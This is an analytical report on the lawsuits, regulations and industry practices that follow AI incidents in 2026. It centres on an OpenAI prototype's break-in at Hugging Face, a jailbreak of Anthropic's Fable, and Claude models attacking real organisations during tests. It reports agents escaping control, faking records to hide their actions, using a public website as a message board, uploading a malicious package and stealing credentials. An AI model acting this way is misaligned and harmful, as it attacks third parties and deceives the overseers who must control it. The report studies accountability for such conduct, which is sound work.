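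As in the suits over Grok, the total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. At $10,000 per violation, a developer would owe $10 million if the court counted 1,000 misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted a million misled users.

The states want changes to ChatGPT as well as money. Some also ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI more than any penalty. The company can't train a separate model for one state, so a restriction there would slow its research everywhere while rivals continued theirs. A state judge may hesitate to issue an order that has such effects outside the state.

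*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, predicts that OpenAI will argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech and that the people harmed were in crisis before they used it. The second argument is less useful here than in *Raine*, because the main question in the states' case is whether OpenAI told the truth about its product. The article also reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, so the company may also have to defend itself under Canadian law.

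### Two large settlements

In August 2026 Meta settled nearly every state's claims over teenagers' addiction to social media by agreeing to pay up to $18 billion and strengthen its protections for children. The eight states suing OpenAI have about 7% of the US population. A proportional share of $18 billion would be about $1.3 billion, or nine days of OpenAI's revenue.

New Mexico won much more on its own. A jury imposed a $375 million penalty for misleading the public about safety, and a judge then ordered another $567 million in relief. The total of $942 million is about $440 for each resident of the state. At the same rate, the eight states would get more than $10 billion from OpenAI. That is still less than the $28 billion that an incident would have to cost Anthropic for a month's delay to pay for itself under the earlier assumptions. If most of the 42 investigating states won as much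 per resident, the total would be well above $28 billion.

Neither figure measures what an AI safety failure would cost a developer. The states' complaint about Meta concerned products that worked as the company intended and that millions of children had used for years. A settlement also reflects what both sides feared from a trial, including what the company's internal documents would have revealed, and we don't yet know what OpenAI's documents contain.

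Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 is an even worse guide. The company had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries, and it agreed to pay around $3,000 for each. The harm came from how Anthropic obtained the books, not from anything its model did, so it would have owed just as much if the model had been perfectly safe. US copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 per work without any proof of loss. The Raines, by contrast, have to prove why their son died. A developer is likely to owe most where violations are easy to count, as the books were, and the law doesn't require proof of what each one caused, so the amount may have little to do with how dangerous its models are.

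### Does the prospect of paying make developers careful?

Suppose a safeguard costing $60 million a year would prevent $100 million of expected harm. If courts made the developer pay for all the harm, it would buy the safeguard.

If only half of the victims can trace their losses to the model and prove their case, the safeguard saves the developer $50 million and is no longer worth its price. This problem is realistic because the developer is often unknown. A court could correct it with punitive damages. If one victim in five wins, awards of five times the harm would restore the original incentive. But the US Supreme Court has said punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so this can't work when only one victim in 50 wins.

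Liability also gives owners too little reason to prevent very large disasters, because they can't lose more than their company is worth. Suppose a $2 billion precaution would lower the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. But it would save the owners of OpenAI, valued at $1.25 trillion in November, at most $1.25 billion, which is less than the precaution costs. They would gain nothing from a safeguard that reduced the damage from $5 trillion to $2.5 trillion, since the company would be bankrupt either way.

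Nuclear power has the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that a 1957 US law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Victims would receive some money quickly, but the cap doesn't limit the damage an accident could do. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap if they obtain a safety certificate. That would reward careful companies but leave victims to bear any losses above the cap.

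The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that a company risked a catastrophe. The company would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it. The Hugging Face break-in would be an obvious candidate for such damages, although a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a careful developer should pay. Under strict liability, a developer would pay for any harm its model caused, however hard it had tried to prevent that harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Yale Journal on Regulation, 2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, partly because it takes more account of benefits that the developer doesn't receive. For example, a model might be worth $10 billion to the world, earn its developer $2 billion and unavoidably do $3 billion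 of harm. The developer would lose $1 billion by releasing it under strict liability, so it wouldn't release it. Under negligence, a careful developer could release the model, but the victims would get nothing.

Because negligence is hard to prove from outside a lab, Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model does something very like a crime or a deliberate wrong, a claimant should be able to reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. He would also let people recover more often for purely financial or emotional harm. Both changes could help a company in Hugging Face's position. Hugging Face had costs to recover, but nobody had been injured, and it could not see how OpenAI had run its tests.

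### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Ramakrishnan argues that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. Society depends on developers to discover these risks, so he considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse".

In an invented example, a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would do $1 billion of harm. A $1 million study would reveal the fault, and repairing it would cost $300 million. The victims would have a 20% chance of winning in court if the developer never looked for the fault, and a 90% chance if its own documents showed that it knew about it.

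| What the developer does | Expected spending on study and repair | Expected damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Looks and repairs any fault | $31 million | $0 | $31 million |
| Looks but ignores any fault | $1 million | $90 million | $91 million |

The developer does best financially by never looking for flaws, even though looking for and repairing them would cost $31 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Without liability, it would have no financial reason to look either, but it might do so out of concern for users. Liability discourages even that, because victims who sue could use any worrying test result as evidence against the developer.

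The lawsuits against OpenAI give this argument some support. The states rely on the company's own account of the Hugging Face break-in, and on whistleblowers who say it knew of dangers in its products. Legal caution may also be why OpenAI's technical report was further from admitting fault than its summary was. But OpenAI published that report while under investigation, so legal risk does not always stop a company from publishing. In a lawsuit, a court can also order a developer to hand over test results that it would never have published.

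The law already protects some attempts to improve safety. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a repair made after an injury as proof of negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. In California, this protection doesn't cover claims in strict product liability. It also doesn't cover a study that revealed the danger before the injury.

More generally, courts can treat the failure to look as negligence. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because a court can use them to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Their main candidate is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. If ignoring such a standard raised the victims' chance of winning from 20% to 50% in the example, never looking would cost the developer $50 million, and doing the study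 would save it money.

A court can find a company negligent even if its rivals are just as careless. In 1932 an American court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugs had none. A radio was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. By the same reasoning, a court might expect a developer to monitor its agents during hacking tests even if no other lab did, since monitoring adds only about 20% to the cost of running them.

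Good records can also protect a careful company. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Decker and Rauhut, who worked with judges, lawyers and insurers and found that nuclear operators could greatly reduce their legal exposure by documenting how they managed risks. But regulators inspect nuclear plants, so an operator has less chance to remain ignorant of its risks. A standard also gives little guidance on dangers nobody has discovered, and companies may lobby to keep it weak.

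The same legal pressure may make developers' promises vaguer. Claimants can measure a company's conduct much more easily against a pledge to halt development under certain conditions than against a pledge to consider halting. Anthropic reduced its exposure to such claims when it loosened its pledge in February 2026, whatever its main reason was. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt, including risks a company would prefer not to find.

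## How do governments respond, and does it last?

Lawsuits mostly apply existing laws to past harm, but governments can also change what every developer must do before the next failure. In 2026 they reacted to three AI controversies in particular: the Grok images, a flaw in the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable model, and the break-in at Hugging Face. They opened many inquiries but made few new rules, and their most forceful order lasted only two weeks.

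### How an event can open the way for a law

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a new law usually needs three things at once: officials who see a problem, a worked-out proposal, and a political mood that favours action. When all three coincide, a "policy window" opens. It closes when attention moves elsewhere or officials feel they have done enough. Drafting a good law can take years, so the proposals that pass tend to have been written before the window opened.

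Thomas Birkland studied the events that open such windows in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or suggests greater harm to come. It affects a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989 is a classic case. Congress had argued over oil spill bills for more than a decade before the spill, and passed one 17 months after it.

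Focusing events don't always settle the argument. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody. Opponents of nuclear power took it as proof that reactors were dangerous, while supporters said the safety systems had worked.

The theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because anyone can say the window was open if a law passed and closed if it didn't. But it does make one testable prediction, which is that new rules should mostly follow incidents for which a proposal was ready, while other incidents should lead mainly to hearings and letters.

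### Grok and the bans on undressing tools

The response to the Grok images fits that prediction well. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 had already made it a crime to create sexual images of adults without their consent, but ministers did not bring that part into force until February 2026, a few weeks after the images spread. In mid-December 2025, just before the scandal, the government had also promised to ban "nudification" tools. It put the ban into the Crime and Policing Bill, which was already before Parliament.

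The offence applies mainly to users, though, and a ban on software designed to undress people may not cover a general image generator like Grok.

The EU also used a law already under discussion. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, mostly to simplify and postpone its requirements. Partly in response to the scandal, the European Parliament and the member states added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. They reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 that gave companies until 2 December to comply with the ban. The same agreement postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

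The bans on undressing tools will probably last, because the victims are easy to identify and developers can comply without slowing their research. Few companies want to defend such tools in public, although xAI is challenging Minnesota's ban in court. The investigations into X and xAI's earlier conduct were still open in early December.

### Two weeks without Fable

The American government was at first much more hostile to regulation. President Trump had rescinded a 2023 order that made frontier developers share safety test results with the government. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes how the government's position changed after Anthropic presented Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, in April 2026. National security officials were alarmed, and financial regulators worried about attacks on banks.

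In early June Trump signed an executive order on AI and cyberattacks. It set up a classified process for testing frontier models' hacking abilities and invited developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

Later that week the government acted far more forcefully, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos and Fable, the public version of Mythos with added safeguards. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's researchers had found they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Fable just by rephrasing a question, and had taken this to the White House. Anthropic responded to the ban by switching both models off for everyone, including its own employees,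 presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality.

The government lifted the restrictions two weeks later. By then Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards.

Birkland's theory doesn't explain this case well. Nobody had reported any harm, and the government knew about the flaw before the public did. Officials could act within days because they already had the power to restrict exports without Congress. They could reverse the order just as quickly, so it left no lasting rule.

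The shutdown probably cost Anthropic more than OpenAI spent on computing for the Hugging Face investigation. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was about $2.6 billion every two weeks. Fable later accounted for 6% of the text that businesses paid Anthropic to process. If its share of revenue was the same, two weeks offline cost Anthropic about $160 million in revenue, more than ten times the highest estimate of OpenAI's computing bill. The true figure could be lower, because Anthropic was smaller in June and customers could switch to its other models. It could also be higher, because Fable was expensive and some customers may have left for good.

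It is doubtful that the flaw deserved such a response. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling this ability a normal feature of any model that can write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal, pointed out that companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so switching them off also hurts defenders. He also objected that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government had decided.

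Still, the government got stronger safeguards in two weeks, much faster than an ordinary investigation. The threat of a shutdown gives developers a good reason to test their safeguards before a release, but it also gives them a reason to keep quiet about flaws they find later and gives rivals a reason to exaggerate those flaws. Amazon sells competing models, but it also owns part of Anthropic, so it had something to lose.

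Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol at first, and the company released it widely on 9 July after talks about its safeguards. The government denied that it was running a de facto licensing system. A developer in this position faces real costs but has no published rule to follow. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought this might make OpenAI hesitate to release its next model.

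### Letters and subpoenas after the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face fits Birkland's definition much better. It was sudden and unusual, it had an identifiable victim, and it suggested that worse could follow. The day after OpenAI admitted its role in the break-in, Kahn and Forlini reported that some experts had long expected governments to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI".

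Governments' first response was weak. On 30 July, Branch complained in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the incident had not yet led to significant congressional oversight. Branch works for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants binding rules. Many more inquiries followed over the next two months.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they wanted | Legal force |
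|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July | The Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee | A briefing | Request |
| By 4 August | 15 Republican state attorneys general | Information about the break-in and OpenAI's safeguards | Demand that could lead to subpoenas or a lawsuit |
| 10 August | Greg Casar and 28 other House Democrats | The logs and answers to 23 questions | Request |
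| 10 September | Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee | Documents and answers to 16 questions | Request that could lead to a subpoena |
| 10 September | Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator | Information that would let federal cybersecurity agencies assess the safety of OpenAI's models | Request |
| End of September | California's attorney general, Rob Bonta | Evidence for his investigation | Subpoena |
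| 16 November | Bonta | A court order and penalties | Lawsuit |

Both parties supported these inquiries, which is unusual in American politics and makes a law somewhat more likely. In a letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), the subcommittee leaders asked why OpenAI seemed to have missed the attack while it was happening. Whitford (2026) reported on the inquiry by Republican attorneys general in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. One of them wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, published by the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July. The model was a prototype that had escaped from a test, and OpenAI never intended to release it. The error matters because a rule about releases would not have applied to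 the prototype.

New revelations kept attention on the subject well after July. Hawley opened his inquiry two weeks after OpenAI published its technical report and two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* quotes Hawley's letter, which mentioned both the report's redactions and the Anthropic researchers who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. A series of events may therefore matter more than a single dramatic one.

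OpenAI's exchange with Rep. Casar shows how little a letter can achieve. The letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) asked for answers by 24 August. OpenAI replied on 31 August, mostly referring him to material it had already published. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and said OpenAI still had not disclosed how often its models had reached the internet without permission, how it had classified them under its own Preparedness Framework, or what had happened to the passwords and data they took. He set a new deadline of 15 September but had no power to enforce it.

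California learned more through its subpoena. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had told the public about only 27 such incidents. The count doesn't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, since it might include an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page. Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI refused to describe all the incidents in detail and instead sent mostly blog posts and redacted messages.

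OpenAI says it has been transparent and has worked constructively with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes its spokesman as saying that the lawsuit singled the company out for a problem every major lab has found. This objection has some merit, because Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI. But a state has to start with one case, and the Hugging Face attack is the most serious that anyone has made public.

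Bonta relies on two old and general areas of law, the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and public nuisance, which means interference with rights that a whole community shares. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each entity, the total would be at most $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. As in the other states' suits, a different way of counting could make it far higher. Bonta also wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models, which probably matters more to the company than the money.

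By early December, the break-in had led to no new binding rules. Hawley's inquiry appears to have published no findings. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, but it had not become law.

### What developers have to report

California's law on AI incidents, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

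Losing control of a model counts under the law only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The same applies to the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The attack injured nobody, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This category comes closer to covering OpenAI's case, because some of its agents faked records to hide what they were doing. The developer must first judge whether that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

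The table compares the three main sets of reporting rules.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and its code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| What developers must report | Injury or death from loss of control or stolen weights, catastrophic harm, some deception by models | Largely the same | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
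| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Did it cover the Hugging Face attack? | No, according to the state | Not yet in force, and probably wouldn't have | Arguably |

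The EU's rules are the broadest, partly because of the code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. The code gives signatories, including OpenAI, five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if no one is injured. Lawyers could still argue about whether the rules cover the Hugging Face attack, because the AI Act mainly covers models on sale in the EU, and the prototype that did most of the damage was not.

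New York gives companies much less time than California does to report an incident, but it defines incidents almost as narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) adds that the state's public records law will not apply to the reports. California also exempts its reports from its public records law.

Neither California nor the European Commission appears to have penalised anyone under these rules by early December 2026, and New York can't until January. In preparation, New York opened its registration website for large developers on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

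The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI, with annualised revenue of $50 billion, takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. If a developer expected reporting an incident to lead to lawsuits costing $50 million, a $1 million penalty would not by itself make reporting worthwhile, even if the state were certain to discover a hidden incident. The developer would need other reasons to report, such as the risk that a court would treat silence as deception. An EU fine of 3% of OpenAI's annualised revenue would be $1.5 billion, large enough to affect the decision.

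Stronger versions of both American laws existed before the break-in. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Eight of the state's members of Congress intervened in the debate, an unusual step. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its author, Scott Wiener, now says that Newsom should have accepted it.

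New York's legislature first passed a RAISE Act with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. After negotiations with the governor, the state replaced it with the current text, which lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million. Legislators weakened both bills when no recent disaster had drawn attention to the danger.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but, after the break-in, asked the state to extend it to models during training and testing. The change would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI was the first major lab to ask for changes to the law.

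That amendment would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would probably not have covered the German website that OpenAI's agents used as a message board in the spring, because edits to a public page don't expose confidential information. Yet those edits were among the earliest signs of trouble. A reporting rule that aims to prevent accidents has to include minor events, even though regulators will then receive many reports that turn out to be unimportant.

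### Why lasting rules are hard to pass

Competition with China is probably the most powerful argument in Washington against regulation. A rule that delays American developers by three months would use up half of a six-month lead. This is a serious objection to limits on training but a poor one to a reporting duty, since a developer can write a report in a few days while its research continues.

Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused much of the work. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Fortune that the United States should therefore support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of Oxford University instead expected governments to restrict open models, and said they would then have to help defend organisations that could no longer use those models to protect themselves.

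Another objection is that rules favour large firms. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". He thought the leading labs wanted rules so complicated that only they could comply. The concern is reasonable in principle. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion but 10% for one earning $100 million. California and New York have partly dealt with this by requiring safety frameworks only from frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, though smaller frontier developers must still report incidents.

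Federal officials have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been less willing to block these laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on them. But Congress has passed little legislation of its own. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that in 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending $32 billion on AI and its safeguards, and that Congress did little to follow up. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly.

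Inquiries can take the place of rules. A letter to Sam Altman lets a legislator show concern without agreeing with anyone on what the law should require. Voluntary measures by companies may also take the place of rules. Branch noted that the industry quickly announced new security partnerships after the break-in. He thought these were useful for sharing expertise but no substitute for standards a government can enforce.

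The three controversies suggest that how much a rule would slow frontier development affects its chances of passing about as much as the severity of the incident does. A ban on undressing tools, which hardly slows that work, passed quickly in Europe. After the most alarming incident of the year, no government had passed a rule on how developers test their best models, which would slow them down. But three cases are very few, and they happened in different political systems. The EU might have passed a rule on testing if the victim had been a European hospital.

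### When a developer pays for insisting on limits

Governments can also punish a company for being too cautious. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions. It ended Anthropic's contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security.

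By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, according to a Pentagon statement quoted by Roytburg. When the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Fable the same month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials gave different reasons for the two decisions. The Pentagon objected to limits on what it could do with Claude, while the Commerce Department acted because it considered safeguards too weak.

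Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations of Anthropic, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other, the Pentagon's designation, by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

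The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. An army has good reason to worry about a supplier that could change or disable the army's software during a war. But a developer needs the same ability to repair or withdraw a dangerous model, as OpenAI did with its prototype in July. If other courts follow this reasoning, developers that want government business may have to give up some control over the models they sell.

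Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth at most $200 million, little more than a day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The label could cost it more, because military contractors may also avoid Claude. But Anthropic gained consumers and business customers after its refusal, so it may well have come out ahead. A less popular company, or one that depended on government contracts, would have had more reason to give in.

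### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January, which will affect inquiries first. Casar and the 28 colleagues who signed his August letter were in the House minority, so they could ask questions but not compel answers. From January their party will choose the committee chairs, who can issue subpoenas. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. OpenAI may therefore have to answer the questions it skipped in August.

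Laws are harder to pass. The newsletter Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature. Without that, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. By Transformer's account, the industry's campaign groups did badly in the elections and groups that favour safety rules did well, but AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

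By Kingdon's reasoning, bills have the best chance if they are already drafted and both parties can support them. A ban on superintelligence has been drafted but probably lacks enough Republican votes. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban is closer to what frightens researchers, but it would restrict work the leading labs already do daily and would revive the argument about China.

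A federal duty to report incidents looks much more achievable. Casar asked for one the day after OpenAI's disclosure. Hawley, a Republican, says Americans deserve to know about other cases of models going rogue, and OpenAI has asked California to broaden its law. State laws could also serve as templates. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that California, New York and Illinois have enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

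Trump might sign a bill only if it overrides those state laws. Developers would then benefit from having one set of rules to follow instead of several. But if Congress adopted California's current definition of an incident and blocked states from going further, another attack like the one on Hugging Face could go unreported nationwide. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois's will take effect the same year.

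## Do incidents make the industry safer?

Governments had added few binding rules by early December 2026, so if the year's incidents made AI development safer, it was mostly because developers changed how they work. Several developers say they have, and outsiders can check their claims against the definition of a mature industry, one in which companies detect failures quickly, report them, share lessons and seldom repeat the same failures. The table adds two criteria, outside investigation and delaying releases, because a company could meet the others while judging its own work or releasing models it thinks unsafe.

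| Test | A good sign | A sign that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faster detection | The developer finds a failure within hours or days | The developer finds few failures |
| Prompt reporting | Victims and the public hear soon afterwards | Many reports, all about trivial cases |
| Outside investigation | Outsiders choose the questions and see the raw records | A reviewer works within limits the company set |
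| Shared lessons | Rivals look for the same fault and fix it | A joint declaration |
| Fewer repeats | The same cause produces fewer failures for each hour of use | The total number of reports falls |
| Delay when safeguards lag | The company postpones something valuable | It postpones a model that wasn't ready anyway |

### What made other industries safer

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. The company that designed the reactor didn't warn its other customers, though one of its engineers urged it to. Eighteen months later a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators made the same mistake and part of the core melted.

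American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. It sends teams that include engineers from other utilities to inspect every plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how INPO graded the plants and shared the grades privately among the chief executives, which embarrassed the worst performers. If embarrassment failed, the federal regulator could close a plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO, which had criticised the plant for years, then wrote to the utility's directors, and the utility's top executives soon left.

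Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the mid-1990s. INPO was not the only cause, because the regulator also tightened its rules and a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. But the utilities had an unusually strong reason to police one another, because they believed that a second accident anywhere could end nuclear power in the United States. The law that caps their liability also makes them share the cost of an accident, so an accident at one plant can cost the owner of every other reactor more than $150 million.

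Aviation learned a similar lesson about near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a ridge near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ridge for the same reason, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up a confidential reporting system that has since received more than two million reports. NASA removes the names and has no power to punish anyone. The FAA normally doesn't penalize pilots who report an honest mistake within ten days. This partly solves the problem that looking for faults creates evidence against whoever finds them. The system protects individuals from the regulator but doesn't protect airlines from lawsuits.

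After a gas leak in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a voluntary set of safety and environmental codes with no penalties for breaking them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for the size of each plant and its type of business. Members had higher emissions to begin with. They improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. The programme had no outside inspectors at the time, so a company could gain the reputation of membership without following the codes.

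A later study, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), found that membership in the programme reduced accidents. The two results are compatible. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe the emissions, so members may have improved mainly where they would suffer the damage themselves.

A regulator that issues permits can suspend them after an incident, as California did with the robotaxi company Cruise. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it pulled over. Cruise showed officials a video but did not point out the dragging. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it considered the company's account misleading.

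Cruise paid federal and state agencies about $2.1 million in fines, a small sum for its owner, General Motors. But losing its permits stopped the business. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by the time it gave up on robotaxis in December 2024. General Motors blamed cost and competition, so the accident was not the only cause, but a company that can't operate falls behind quickly. Cruise's rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

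| | Licence to lose? | Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Inspector with access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, through the law as well as public opinion | Yes |
| Airlines | Yes | Somewhat | Yes |
| Chemical companies in Responsible Care, 1990s | Not under the programme | Somewhat | Not under the programme |
| Robotaxis in California | Yes | Little, in Cruise's case | Partly, through compulsory crash reports |
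| Frontier AI developers | No | Yes through politics, but rivals may gain customers | Only if the developer invites one |

Frontier AI most resembles Responsible Care. The two-week ban on Fable was about as severe as losing a licence, but Anthropic had no published conditions to meet and no routine inspection to pass. AI developers also have less reason to help one another than the utilities had. Each utility mostly served its own region, so it lost nothing by telling another about a faulty valve, but OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers.

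### The search for unnoticed break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face on 21 July 2026 led at least one rival to check its own tests. Two days later, Anthropic stopped its hacking tests and began searching their records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day it had identified three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

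The models were trying to retrieve secret information from a fictional company. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the test environment left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional one's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the registry where most Python programmers download shared code. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

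These break-ins happened in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. The rate is low, but a lab that repeats its tests hundreds of thousands of times should expect such behaviour again unless it changes something.

The first search also missed a case. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

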